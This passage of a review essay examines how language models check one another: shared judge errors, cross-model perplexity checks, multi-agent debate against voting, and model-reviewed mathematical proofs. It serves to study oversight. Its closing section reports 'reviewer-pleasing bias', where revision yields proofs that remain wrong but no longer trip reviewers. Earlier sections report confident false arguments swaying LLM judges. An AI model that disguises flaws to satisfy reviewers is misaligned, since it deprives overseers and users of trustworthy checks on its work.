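Adding more judges at this correlation never raises the number of effective votes above 2.6. The nine-judge panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. The three most correlated pairs were all made up of judges from different model families, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the number of effective votes to 1.93.

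Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, where a "wrong" verdict may just be a minority opinion. But even on the items where at least 80% of people agreed, nine judges were worth only 2.67 votes.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, studied groups of models instead of pairs. On 17 of 330 MATH-500 problems, all 67 models in the pool failed. The models came from 21 providers and included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. A system that takes one answer from each model and returns one of them can't score above 94.8% on these 330 problems, however good its evaluator is.

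Pairwise correlations would not have revealed this. Suppose three models each fail half of all problems, and any two fail together on a quarter of them, as independent models would. All three might fail together on a quarter of the problems or on none, and the pairwise figures would be the same. In Chen's data, a statistical model fitted to every pair predicted that all 67 would fail together on 2.3% of the problems, less than half of the 5.2% observed. With only seventeen problems, a few faulty answer keys would make a noticeable difference.

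Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open models from five families judge the same true and false statements. They measured the effect of family with probes, which are simple classifiers that read a verdict from the numbers inside a model, so the result may not hold exactly for written verdicts. They fitted two kinds of probe. The table sets their correlations beside those of the other two studies:

| Study | Task | Same family | Different families |
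|---|---|---|---|
| Chen | Mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen | Harder exam questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Kohli | Relation between two sentences | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, first probe | True or false statements | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, second probe | True or false statements | 0.42 | 0.35 |

The difference always has the same sign and is always small. It nearly vanishes for the quantity that matters most to an overseer, the share of false statements that both models accept. With the first probe, this share was 9.8% for two models of the same family and 8.9% for two models of different families. With the second, the figures were 8.4% and 8.9%. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of models matters a great deal, but family is a poor guide to choosing them.

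This doesn't quite contradict Lu and colleagues. Gorbett and colleagues compared two evaluators on statements that neither had written. Self-verification is a much harsher test, because every wrong answer is one that the model has already given as correct. Switching from self-verification to almost any other competent model may help a good deal, while switching from a related evaluator to an unrelated one may help only a little. The different generators in Lu and colleagues' groups could account for some of the remaining difference between the two papers' results.

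An overseer without an answer key can still detect some shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues show both models a statement and its opposite, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". Exactly one is true, so if both models accept both sentences, they share an error. On three of the data sets, between 8 and 37% of the statements that a typical pair of models both accepted in their text verdicts were false. Using this test, an overseer could prove that at least 2 to 11% were false. The test misses cases where both models accept the false sentence and reject the true one, because without an answer key these look the same as cases where both models are right.

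### Disagreement as a warning

If models often share errors, agreement between them is weak evidence that an answer is right. Disagreement can still be informative. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, use a second model without asking it for a verdict. It reads the question and the first model's answer, and the software records the probability it gave to each token of that answer. The score is the perplexity:

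perplexity = exp(−(1/*T*) Σ ln *p*<sub>*t*</sub>)

Here *T* is the number of tokens in the answer and *p*<sub>*t*</sub> is the probability that the second model gave to token *t*. For an answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.02, the perplexity is 10. In the paper's example, Llama-3-8B answers that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, and Qwen2.5-7B gives that year a low probability, which flags the error. The second model generates no text, so the check takes little compute.

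They tested this with seven models of up to 8 billion parameters. On MMLU's exam questions, a randomly chosen wrong answer had a higher perplexity under the second model than a randomly chosen right one 73% of the time, averaged over 15 pairs of models. The figure was 59% using the first model's own uncertainty, and guessing would give 50%. The best result was 90%, when Qwen-7B checked OLMo-7B's answers, for which OLMo-7B's own uncertainty was useless.

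Other pairs did much worse:

| Task | First model | Second model | Second model's perplexity | First model's own uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | OLMo-7B | Qwen-7B | 90% | 50% |
| MMLU | Mistral-7B | OLMo-7B | 58% | 72% |
| Trivia with a source text | OLMo-7B | Qwen-7B | 47% | 64% |
| Trivia with a source text | Mistral-7B | Qwen-7B | 42% | 85% |
| GSM8K | Gemma-270M | Qwen-0.5B | 50% | 45% |

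Qwen's perplexity tended to be slightly lower on Mistral's wrong answers than on its right ones, giving a score of 42%. Gorbett and Jana attribute this to shared gaps in knowledge, since the two models are almost equally accurate on this task, but shared gaps can't fully explain it. In the same reading, they also measured Qwen's general uncertainty, regardless of which tokens the answer contained, and this measure scored 77%. Qwen's predictions therefore evidently carried some information about which answers were wrong. Perplexity also penalises right answers in unexpected words, which may have been the larger problem here.

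They conclude that on exam questions a diverse model of the same size is enough, because results did not depend on how much more accurate the second model was. I don't think the data establish that diversity is the cause, since the experiment has no same-size pairs from the same family for comparison. Its two same-family pairs, each a small model checked by a larger one, reached 84% and 82% on MMLU, well above the average. The second model was also never less accurate than the first, so the tests don't cover a weaker model checking a stronger one.

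How one uses the second model can matter more than which model it is. On GSM8K, perplexity averaged 62% and asking the second model whether the answer was right averaged 60%. Having it solve the problem itself and comparing the answers reached 90%, but this takes more compute because the second model has to write out a full solution.

### Training on other models' answers

A system can also use other models during training, so that the generator improves and no second model is needed afterwards. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, tried this with three small models, Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, and no answer key. For each problem, the procedure is:

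1. The models answer one after another, each reading the earlier answers. The last answer serves as the reference.
2. For each of the other models, compute *r*, the amount by which reading its own answer raises the log-probability it gives to the reference.
3. Convert this to a weight, 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>*r*/3</sup>).
4. Train each of these models on its own answer, scaling the update by the weight. Train the last model on the reference without scaling.

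The weight is 0.5 if a model's answer doesn't change the probability of the reference, and 0.27 if the answer makes the reference about twenty times more probable (*r* is 3). The order of the models changes with each of the five passes through the data so that different models write the reference.

The new method raised average accuracy by 2.2 points on MATH-500 problems with whole-number answers, 3.0 on simultaneous equations and 4.3 on arithmetic word problems. Ordinary self-training, in which a model trains on its own answers, did worse in every case, though sometimes by less than the variation between runs. Training on majority-vote answers also did worse. On the arithmetic problems, for example, Qwen reached 90.2% with the new method, 86.9% with majority-vote training and 83.2% with ordinary self-training. The models were tested on the same problems they had trained on, though without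 seeing the correct answers, so it is unclear how much of the improvement would carry over to new problems.

Feng and colleagues also measured how much each model's accuracy would improve if another model, or the model itself, chose among several of its answers. Before training, the best chooser was usually another model. This is weak evidence for using a different model, because two of the three possible choosers were other models, so one of them would be best two thirds of the time by chance. After training, the improvement from the best chooser was 26 to 40% smaller, which is consistent with the generators having learned some of the evaluators' knowledge.

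It is less clear why the method works. Feng and colleagues say that the weights correct the models that are out of line with the group. But the update makes a model more likely to repeat the answer it gave, most strongly when that answer was a poor guide to the reference. On its own, this would entrench disagreement. The benefit may come from something else, such as each model after the first reading the others' answers before writing its own, and so training on better solutions than it would have found alone. The comparisons with simpler training methods don't test this, because they change both the weights and whether the models read each other's answers.

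## What does debate add to voting and judging?

Models can also use one another's answers without any training, by debating before they settle on a final answer. The first experiments suggested that debate works better than voting. Later experiments found that voting alone usually does about as well or better, and that debate helps only if something in it favours right answers over wrong ones.

### Who evaluates in a debate?

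Du and colleagues mostly used three copies of one ChatGPT model as the agents. The agents first answer separately. The software then pastes the other agents' answers and reasoning into each agent's conversation, which still contains its own earlier answer, and asks for an updated answer. If the agents still disagree after a fixed number of rounds, the final answer is usually the most common one.

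Each agent thus evaluates the other answers while writing its own, and it expresses its verdict only by changing or keeping its answer. Du and colleagues found that agents gave up their earlier answers rather easily, whereas in self-critique they cling to them. When the prompt presented the other answers as "additional advice", agents kept their own answers longer, and the final answers were better.

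Du and colleagues found that debate among three agents over two rounds solved 85% of GSM8K's school math problems, compared with 81% for a majority vote and 77% for a single agent. Each figure is uncertain by about four points, so debate's lead over voting could be due to chance. The lead was larger on arithmetic problems with six two-digit numbers, where debate scored 82% and voting 69%. But debate used at least six answers per question, while voting used only three. On the factual tasks, the study compared debate only with single agents.

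Debate originally had a separate evaluator: the debaters only argued, and a judge decided. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018) as a way for people to oversee AI systems. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) describes debate's purpose as exposing hidden contradictions through structured back-and-forth.

*Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* keeps this division but makes the judge a language model. One of its puzzles asks how many turns a small circle makes when it rolls once around a circle with three times its radius. The answer is four, not the tempting three, because the trip around the large circle adds a turn. A single model answered three and kept that answer after reflection. In the debate, the second debater, instructed to disagree with the first, brought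 up the extra turn, and the judge chose four.

On 200 puzzles chosen because their obvious answer is wrong, GPT-3.5 got 26% right alone, 29.5% with a majority vote and 37% with a judged debate. Such puzzles are about the worst case for voting. The debate also added both a judge and an order for one side to disagree, so the gain could come from the disagreement rather than the judge.

Evaluators can also debate among themselves about a finished piece of work. In ChatEval, which Motger and colleagues use as their worked example, three agents with different personalities discuss the quality of a text. The system then takes a majority vote on categorical verdicts and averages numerical ones. The generator takes no part. Among the 151 debate designs in their review, the group makes the final decision in 52% and a judge does in 39%.

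### Debate against a plain vote

If a debate ends with a vote, some of its success may come from the vote alone. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, separated the two by counting the agents' first answers, before any of them had read another's. They used five copies of Qwen2.5-7B or of Llama-3.1-8B on seven benchmarks:

- arithmetic;
- GSM8K's school problems;
- exam questions in professional medicine;
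- exam questions in formal logic;
- HellaSwag, where the task is to pick the likeliest continuation of a text;
- common-sense questions;
- HH-RLHF, where the task is to predict which of two replies people preferred.

The experiments covered three forms of debate. In the first, each agent read all the other agents' answers. In the second, each agent read only the answers of a few neighbours. In the third, a central agent gathered the answers and wrote the updated one. The table gives average accuracy over the seven benchmarks.

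| Method | Rounds of debate | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | None | 72.0% | 62.0% |
| Majority vote | None | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Agents read all the others | 2 | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Agents read all the others | 5 | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Agents read a few others | 2 | 73.3% | 69.9% |
| Agents read a few others | 5 | 71.6% | 67.5% |
| Central agent | 2 | 65.5% | 60.9% |
| Central agent | 5 | 66.7% | 56.7% |

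The vote beat every form of debate on average, although each debate used several times as much compute. For Qwen, the whole lead comes from arithmetic. The vote was right 99% of the time there, while the accuracy of agents that read all the others' answers fell to 76% after two rounds and 67% after five. On the other six benchmarks together, the vote and the best debate tied at about 73%. For Llama, the vote still led by two points without arithmetic. The results are therefore stronger evidence that debate doesn't reliably help than that it generally does harm.

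The pattern held in most of the further tests. With Qwen2.5-32B, voting scored 94.3% on GSM8K and the best debate scored 94.0%, and the two tied on HellaSwag. Choi and colleagues also gave the agents different personas. A team that included a doctor and a psychologist scored 84.2% on the medical questions by debating and 82.4% by voting. On school mathematics, a team with a mathematician, a lawyer, an economist and a programmer scored 89.0% at best by debating and 93.7% by voting.

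In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) later ran debates of five agents over five rounds with the same two small models. Voting beat ordinary debate in 11 of 16 comparisons. The five exceptions included the two hardest question sets, formal logic and the GPQA science questions, for both models. Agents give more varied first answers to hard questions, so they have more alternatives to discuss.

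### Why talk alone changes nothing on average

Choi and colleagues explain their results with a mathematical model that resembles drawing balls from an urn. Suppose the urn holds three balls for the right answer and two for a wrong one. Draw a ball at random, and return it with another of the same kind. With probability 0.6 the share of right balls becomes 4/6, and with probability 0.4 it becomes 3/6. The expected share is:

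0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.6

This is the share the urn started with, and the same holds for every later draw. Any single run can drift towards the right or the wrong answer, but the average share over many runs stays the same. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale.

In the model, each agent works like an urn. It has a number for every possible answer, and the chance that it gives an answer is that answer's number divided by the total. (Strictly, the agent first draws a set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution with these numbers, but the chance comes out the same.) After each round, it adds one to the number of every answer it has read, counting its own. Suppose its numbers add up to *A*, its belief in the right answer is *p*, and it reads *n* answers from agents whose average belief is also *p*. It then expects *np* of those answers to be right, so its expected new belief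 is:

(*Ap* + *np*) / (*A* + *n*) = *p*

A vote does improve on the individual agents. If five agents answer independently, each with a 0.6 chance of being right, the chance that at least three are right is:

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.683

Five agents that each answer once and then debate for two rounds produce 15 answers. A vote over 15 independent answers would be right with probability 0.787. Choi and colleagues prove that a large enough vote is almost always right if the right answer is the single most likely one, even if its probability is well below half. When a wrong answer is more likely, voting lowers accuracy. With two possible answers and a 0.4 chance that each agent is right, a vote of five agents is right only 31.7% of the time.

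Under this model, a vote after the debate is slightly less accurate than a vote before it. Suppose five agents each start with the numbers 3 and 2. After one round, each agent is still right with probability 0.6 on average, but they now tend to be right or wrong together because all have read the same five answers. This lowers the chance that their majority is right from 0.683 to 0.667. Consistent with the model, Choi and colleagues found that the agents' average accuracy hardly changed from round to round. But the loss of independence cannot fully explain Qwen's 67% in arithmetic, because a single agent scored 81%. Some agents must have changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse.

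The theorem assumes that the agents are similar, or at least that each agent's belief matches the average of those it reads. Choi and colleagues extend it to dissimilar agents and show that a measure of the group's overall belief still stays level, so mixing agents is not enough by itself to avoid the result.

The assumption about updating matters more, because it leaves out evaluation. An agent in the model adds one to its count for any answer, right or wrong, however good the argument behind it. The theorem therefore shows what happens when agents only count opinions, and it doesn't prove that real agents can do no better. If the agents gave right answers more weight, their beliefs would drift towards the right answer. In the urn, returning a right ball with two more of its kind and a wrong ball with only one more raises the expected share of right balls after one draw from 0.6 to 0.629.

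### Giving right answers more weight

Choi and colleagues tested the most direct way to preserve correct answers during debate, which is to use the answer key to lock them. Agents with wrong answers continued revising. With Qwen and five rounds in which agents read all the others, average accuracy rose from 71% to 83%, well above the accuracy of voting. A real system wouldn't have the answer key, so this result only shows how much a perfect evaluator inside the debate would help.

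They also tried two methods that need no answer key and instead treat the majority answer as correct. In the first, an agent whose answer matches the previous round's majority keeps it. In the second, each agent adopts the majority answer with a probability of 30% and otherwise generates a new answer. Both raised Qwen's average above that of ordinary debate, but only to 76.3% at most, compared with 76.9% from voting on the first answers. These methods therefore mainly undo losses caused by the debate itself.

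Zhu and colleagues changed both the start of the debate and the way agents read one another. They sampled ten answers and started the debate with five, chosen to include as many different answers as possible. For Qwen, this raised the share of debates in which at least one agent starts with the right answer from 79% to 91%. But it can also lower the share of starting answers that are right. If eight of the ten answers are right and the two wrong ones differ, the chosen five contain both wrong answers and three right ones, so the share of right answers falls from 80% to 60%. Zhu and colleagues prove that variety helps if a debate's chance of success never falls as the number of different answers grows, but cases like this one could violate that condition. In their experiments, variety alone beat the vote in 11 of 16 comparisons.

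For the second change, agents state a confidence from 0 to 10 with each answer. Models tend to be overconfident, so Zhu and colleagues trained theirs with a reward that, apart from scaling, is:

*z* ln *w* + (1 − *z*) ln(1 − *w*)

Here *w* is the stated confidence, converted to a number between 0 and 1, and *z* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. An agent that states 0.9 loses 0.11 if it is right and 2.30 if it is wrong. Its expected loss is lowest when it states its true chance of being right. A further reward for correct answers trained the agents to use other agents' confidence when revising. Zhu and colleagues prove that the expected belief in the right answer rises over the rounds if more confident answers are right more often and agents give those answers more weight.

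Debate with both changes beat the vote in all 16 comparisons, by between 0.2 and 7.1 points. The comparison favours debate, because the vote used five answers while debate started from ten, and the voted answers apparently came from models without the extra training. A fairer baseline would be a vote among ten first answers from the trained model. Zhu and colleagues did isolate the effect of confidence by training other agents to pick the best answer without rewarding accurate confidence. These agents did worse in 15 of the 16 comparisons.

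### Debates among judges

Debate has a somewhat better record when the agents are judges. In *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025) had groups of seven judges debate for up to ten rounds, stopping early if all agreed. They used six benchmarks, including LLMBar, which tests whether a judge can tell which of two outputs better follows an instruction. Across 22 model-benchmark pairings, debate beat a majority vote 15 times, lost six times and tied once.

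The gains from debate were mostly smaller than their standard errors. Gemini 2.0 Flash had one of the largest, rising from 77.8% to 81.8% on LLMBar. The worst loss was bigger, with Llama-3.1-8B falling from 81.8% to 74.0% on BIG-Bench, a set of reasoning tasks. Gemini, the strongest model overall, gained on all six benchmarks, while the smaller models had mixed results. This pattern would make sense if debate helps when agents evaluate well, but one strong model is weak evidence for that.

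Hu and colleagues also prove that debate beats voting, which seems to contradict the martingale theorem, but their agents follow a different rule. Each answer reflects some underlying interpretation of the task, and the agents infer which interpretation best explains both the task and the answers they have read. Hu and colleagues assume that the task itself fits the true interpretation best, and that at least one first answer comes from that interpretation. Agents that reason this way evaluate answers as they read them, which the agents in Choi and colleagues' model never do. The six losses suggest that real judges have this ability only in part.

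The judges also converged quickly. By the second round on JudgeBench, another judging benchmark, most groups had either all seven judges right or none. Hu and colleagues use this to save computation. They fit a statistical curve to the number of correct judges after each round and stop the debate once the curve has barely changed for two rounds in a row. This lowered accuracy by less than 0.7 points on every benchmark. But the curve describes how many judges are correct, so anyone using the rule needs some questions with known answers.

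### How right answers get lost

A debate can improve its agents' answers only if the agents correct more errors than they introduce. The same is true of self-critique, but in a debate the pressure to change an answer comes from other agents. Wynn and colleagues measured corrections and new errors in groups of three agents drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They tested ten combinations, from three copies of one model to one of each, on 100 questions per benchmark, with five repetitions.

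Wynn and colleagues compared two rounds of debate with a vote on the agents' first answers. Debate lowered accuracy for all ten groups of agents on common-sense questions, for seven on MMLU's exam questions, and for four on GSM8K. More agents switched from a right answer to a wrong one than from wrong to right. An agent with a right answer was most likely to abandon it when no other agent agreed. Telling the agents that they would receive a payoff only for correct answers did not significantly reduce the harmful changes, and in many cases there were more of them.

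The mixed groups show a further problem:

| Group | Benchmark | Vote | After debate | GPT-4o-mini alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of each model | MMLU | 57.8% | 63.4% | 82.6% |
| One GPT-4o-mini, two Mistral | MMLU | 65.8% | 58.8% | 82.6% |
| One GPT-4o-mini, two Llama | GSM8K | 88.4% | 92.8% | 93.2% |

In the first and third groups, debate clearly beat the vote, probably because the strongest agent could persuade others that would have outvoted it. Asking the strongest agent alone would have worked better still, so a designer who knows which model is strongest gains nothing from either method in these groups.

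*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) covers a much larger collection of debates, with 7,300 runs on questions about finance, medicine, ethics, code and other subjects. It compares 3,211 failures that lasted more than one round with 500 successes. Reasoning errors were equally common in both groups, at 35%, but agents failed to correct an earlier error in 94% of the failed debates, compared with 37% of the successful ones. Part of this difference follows from the definition of failure, because a debate that ends on a wrong answer has left an error uncorrected.

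Their figures on majorities are more informative, and less gloomy than the rest of the study:

| Majority after the first round | Final answer | Share of debates |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 35.0% |
| Right | Wrong | 3.6% |
| Wrong | Right | 20.7% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 40.6% |

By these numbers, the majority was right in 39% of debates after the first round and the final answer was right in 56%, so the later rounds helped substantially. Right answers that only a minority held at first won in 5.8% of debates and lost in 13.5%. Pitre and colleagues stress the losses, but a majority vote on the first answers would also have gotten the 5.8% wrong.

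Much of the improvement may come from new evidence introduced during debate. Some of these agents could look things up, unlike those in Choi and colleagues' experiments. On the medical questions, 56% of debates recovered from a wrong majority, but fewer than 1% did so because of a minority that had been right from the start, so the right answer must mostly have emerged later. When Pitre and colleagues compared designs on the same questions, giving agents a retrieval tool cut the failure rate from 75% to 36% on two question sets that require combining several facts. Using seven agents instead of three had no significant effect on failures. On ethical questions, where agents have little to look up, debate lowered the share of right answers from 70.5% to 61.5%.

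A confident tone can also make a bad argument persuasive. Wynn and colleagues describe an experiment by Mahak Agarwal and Divyam Khanna (2025) in which one agent stated a true answer calmly and another argued for a false one with confidence and emotion. The language-model judge often chose the false answer, with high confidence. Pitre and colleagues found that agents grow more confident during a debate even when they are wrong, and advise against using stated confidence to decide which agents to trust. Zhu and colleagues' method relies on confidence, but only after training has linked it to correctness.

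The probabilities a model gives its own tokens are a poor sign of the quality of its criticism, at least in essay scoring. In *The Confident Liar*, Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026) recorded the probability that GPT-4o-mini gave to each token while debating how to score school essays. One agent argued for a score and a second criticised the argument. GPT-5-mini then graded the reasoning of both. The correlation between token probability and grade averaged 0.34 for the first agent and 0.18 for the critic. These figures overstate the relationship, because the researchers tried many ways of summarising the probabilities and kept the strongest correlation each time. Despite the paper's title, they don't count how often confident agents argued badly, and they report no results on whether the final scores were right.

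### An evaluator after the debate

Ordinary debate lacks a way to prefer a good answer that few agents hold, and a separate evaluator could add one. But agents have often converged by the end of a debate, and an evaluator that sees just their final answers can then only accept or reject the consensus. To recover the correct minority answers in Pitre and colleagues' debates, it would also need to see the first-round answers.

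An evaluator could also decide between rounds which answers the agents read. Suppose each answer is right with probability 0.6, and a verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Then about 82% of the accepted answers are right, and even agents that only count opinions would move towards the truth. But the same verifier could choose among the first answers without a debate, so debate would have to add something else. It might add criticism. An objection such as "the small circle also turns once by going around" gives an evaluator a specific claim to check, which is easier than finding the flaw unaided. However, the evaluator would also read persuasive but wrong arguments, which could mislead it.

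Existing results on this are indirect and not very encouraging. The central agent in Choi and colleagues' experiment resembles an evaluator, since it reads all the answers and settles on one. With Qwen, it scored 43% on arithmetic after two rounds, compared with 99% for the vote. It scored one to three points higher than the vote on medicine, HellaSwag and common sense. Unlike an evaluator that only selects, however, this agent writes its own answer and can introduce new errors. Pitre and colleagues found that putting agents in a hierarchy made them switch back and forth less but did not reduce failures overall. They recommend supervisors that check evidence and question claims, but did not test such supervisors against a vote.

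*Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* comes closest to a direct test, with a small comparison that changes the judge while keeping the debaters' model the same. The task was to translate ambiguous Chinese sentences, and people rated the translations from 1 to 5. Replacing a Vicuna-13B judge with the stronger GPT-3.5 raised the rating from 3.20 to 3.25 when the debaters were Vicuna models, and from 3.47 to 3.69 when they were GPT-3.5. The better judge therefore helped more when the debaters were stronger. The judge also decides when a debate stops, so part of the gain may come from better timing. The paper also reports that a judge tends to favor the debater that runs on the same model as the judge.

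A proper test would take one fixed set of first answers and choose a final answer in four ways: a vote before the debate, a vote after it, an evaluator that reads only the first answers, and the same evaluator reading both the first answers and the debate. If each method used the same amount of computation, comparing the last two would show whether the debate helps the evaluator. None of the experiments discussed here makes that comparison. Motger and colleagues, whose search for studies ended in July 2025, found that researchers typically vary one part of a debate at a time. They report that the interaction between how agents debate and how the system decides has not been studied.

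## How reliable are proofs that language models write and review?

Majority voting, which did well against debate, can't be used for written proofs. Two correct proofs of the same theorem may share hardly a sentence, so a program can't pick out the most common one. Comparing their conclusions doesn't help, because the problem usually states the conclusion and a wrong proof ends with it too. A person or a model therefore has to read the argument. Since 2025 language models have done much of this reading, and mathematicians have graded enough of the results to give some idea of how reliable it is.

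### Revising a proof until it passes

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for high-school students, sets six problems that each require a full proof. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, had a single model write, check and revise solutions to the 2025 problems, without web search, code or other tools. Their procedure has six steps:

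1. The model writes a solution. The prompt warns that a right answer from flawed reasoning counts as a failure, and asks for partial results if the model can't finish.
2. The model reviews and improves its solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro can spend at most 32,768 tokens on thinking in one call and almost always used them up in the first step, so this step mostly gives it room to continue.
3. With a new prompt, the model acts as verifier. It checks the solution line by line and writes a bug report, but may not repair anything. The report separates critical errors, which break the argument, from justification gaps, where the conclusion may be true but the argument for it is incomplete.
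4. Optionally, the model reviews the report and deletes mistaken complaints.
5. The model revises the solution in the light of the report, and the procedure returns to step 3.
6. The system accepts a solution that passes the verifier five times, and gives up on one that keeps showing critical errors or major gaps.

The pipeline solved five of the six problems with each of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5. MathArena, a project that tests models on recent contests, had tried the same models without the pipeline. Each model wrote 32 solutions to a problem and picked one for human graders. Gemini scored 31.6%, Grok 21.4% and GPT-5 38.1%.

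In both cases a model judged its own work. MathArena used the verdict only to select a solution, while the pipeline used the criticism to rewrite one, which can help even when none of the 32 first attempts is sound. But no one compared the two using equal computation, and the pipeline may run many times on one problem. Huang and Yang also noticed clear improvement in the second step, before verification began, so some of the gain probably comes from extra thinking time.

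The first version of Huang and Yang's pipeline gave Gemini hints on two problems (to try induction on one and coordinates on the other). The pipeline later solved both without hints, using more computation. A contest for university students, held after Huang and Yang had released their code, was a better test. MathArena ran the pipeline on the contest problems with Gemini 2.5 Pro and gave it a score of 94.5%, which would have placed third among 434 participants. Gemini alone scored 57.7% and would have placed 92nd.

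Huang and Yang did not measure their verifier's accuracy. They report from long use that it seldom misses a critical error, that a few more runs would very likely catch one it has missed, and that it sometimes objects to gaps no mathematician would mind. The rule that a proof must pass five times depends on the second observation. Suppose the verifier passes 30% of flawed proofs on each reading. If its misses are independent, only 0.2% of flawed proofs pass all five readings. But if a tenth of flawed proofs contain an error the model can never detect, and it misses the errors in the rest 22% of the time, it still passes about 30% on one reading, and about 10% pass all five. The rule also rejects more correct proofs, since a verifier that accepts 90% of them on one reading accepts only 59% five times in a row.

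### From contest problems to open ones

Contest problems have solutions that fit on a few pages and that graders already know. Google DeepMind's Aletheia, which runs on the Gemini Deep Think model, applies the kind of loop used on those problems to research problems. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes its three parts as a generator, a verifier and a reviser. The generator writes a candidate proof and the verifier checks it. A proof with small faults goes to the reviser and then back to the verifier, while a fundamentally flawed one goes back to the generator, which tries again.

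Aletheia's developers tried it on 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that a public database listed as open. Human experts reached a clear verdict on 200 of the candidate answers that had passed the system's own checks, finding 137 fundamentally wrong and 63 technically correct. Only 13 of the 63 answered the question Erdős had meant. The other 50 were valid proofs of a reading of the problem, often a trivial one, that missed its point. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, credits Aletheia with solving four of the open problems autonomously.

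The verifier could still have been useful despite these figures, because a generator is rarely right on open problems. If about one candidate in 23 was right initially, a verifier that multiplied the odds of correctness by ten would still end with 63 right answers in 200. The 50 misread problems are a different kind of failure. The verifier checked the proofs against the same written statement that the generator had used, so nothing in the loop could reveal that the statement was a poor version of the real question.

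Aletheia did better on First Proof, a set of ten lemmas that eleven mathematicians took from their own unpublished research in February 2026. Liu reports that a majority of expert assessors accepted six of its proofs, and that about five by an internal OpenAI model held up after expert review. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) explains that the organisers treated the first round as an informal experiment and did not grade the answers. They then ran a graded benchmark with four systems from March to June 2026.

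### Reviewers that must all approve

Google DeepMind released its AI co-mathematician, a system of agents that includes reviewers, to a small group of mathematicians in May 2026. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes how a coordinating agent agrees on goals with the user and starts several lines of work in parallel, each ending in a written report. Several reviewer agents examine each report's logic, references and code, and all must approve it before the system marks it as finished. If the agent in charge of the report can't satisfy them, it can pass the problem to the coordinator. The user then sees the report with a prominent warning that it may contain unresolved faults.

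The reviewers persist from one round to the next, so they can check whether a revision has met their earlier objections. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) describes Rethlas, another group's system, as a loop between a generation agent and a verification agent. Liu adds that the generator keeps its notes throughout, but each submission goes to a verifier with a fresh context that contains only the proof and its references. A fresh verifier can't grow used to an argument over ten rounds of discussion, but it also can't tell when the generator has left a question from the previous round unanswered. Neither group has compared the two arrangements.

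Epoch AI, a research organisation that tests models, ran the co-mathematician on the hardest tier of its FrontierMath benchmark without letting the developers see the problems. The system solved 23 of 48 problems (48%), while Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model it is built on, had scored 19%. The difference can't be credited to review alone, because the base model ran with Epoch's standard tools and a token limit, while the co-mathematician used its own tools, had no limit on model calls and could work for up to 48 hours on a problem. Nobody has run the system with its reviewers switched off, so the effect of review hasn't been measured separately.

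Zheng and colleagues' account of an internal benchmark suggests several reasons why the system did better than the plain models. On one problem, reviewers caught logical errors like those the plain models had made. On another, the system turned the question into one that a standard solver could answer, and on a third it looked up the exact statement of a theorem. FrontierMath grades only the final answer, so its score doesn't measure how many of the written arguments were sound.

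The best evidence that review helped comes from a single problem in the Kourovka Notebook, a long-running collection of open problems in group theory. A presentation describes a group by generators and the relations they satisfy. The problem is whether every finite group has a finite presentation in which removing any one relation would make the group infinite. The mathematician Marc Lackenby typed in the problem, and the system started one line of work to prove the statement and another to disprove it.

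One of these lines produced presentations without the property. The same group might still have another presentation that works, so the question remained open, and the agent proposed to stop there with a sharper conjecture. A reviewer then noticed a method that might prove the original statement, and the agent pursued it instead. A reviewer found a gap in the resulting proof, and the system presented the proof to Lackenby as incorrect. He read it anyway and found what he called a "really, really clever proof strategy". When he read the reviewer's objection, he realised he knew how to fill the gap. The completed proof shows that the answer to the problem is yes. Lackenby later generalised the result and submitted his text for another review, which found two small faults.

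The reviewer's criticism was much more useful than a plain rejection would have been, because it identified the missing step and the system had kept the failed proof for Lackenby to read. The generator and evaluator were not fully separate in this case, since a reviewer supplied the central idea. The process also needed an expert. Lackenby thinks the system works best for users who know the area, and Zheng and colleagues say that some other early users found it less effective.

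### When revision hides the error

Each revision gives a flawed argument another chance to pass review. When an agent can't repair the flaw but must still satisfy the reviewers, it sometimes ends up with a version that is still wrong but in which they no longer detect the error. Zheng and colleagues, who describe this problem, call it *reviewer-pleasing bias*. They consider it relatively rare, but add that people also find such arguments hard to untangle.

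Repeated review can hide a flaw in a proof instead of fixing it, even if no agent intends this. Each revision changes the text where the reviewer objected, and the loop ends when the reviewer has no more objections. That can happen because the author repaired the step or because the new wording makes the flaw harder to notice. Sampling many proofs and keeping the one with the highest score can cause a similar problem when the score is imperfect.

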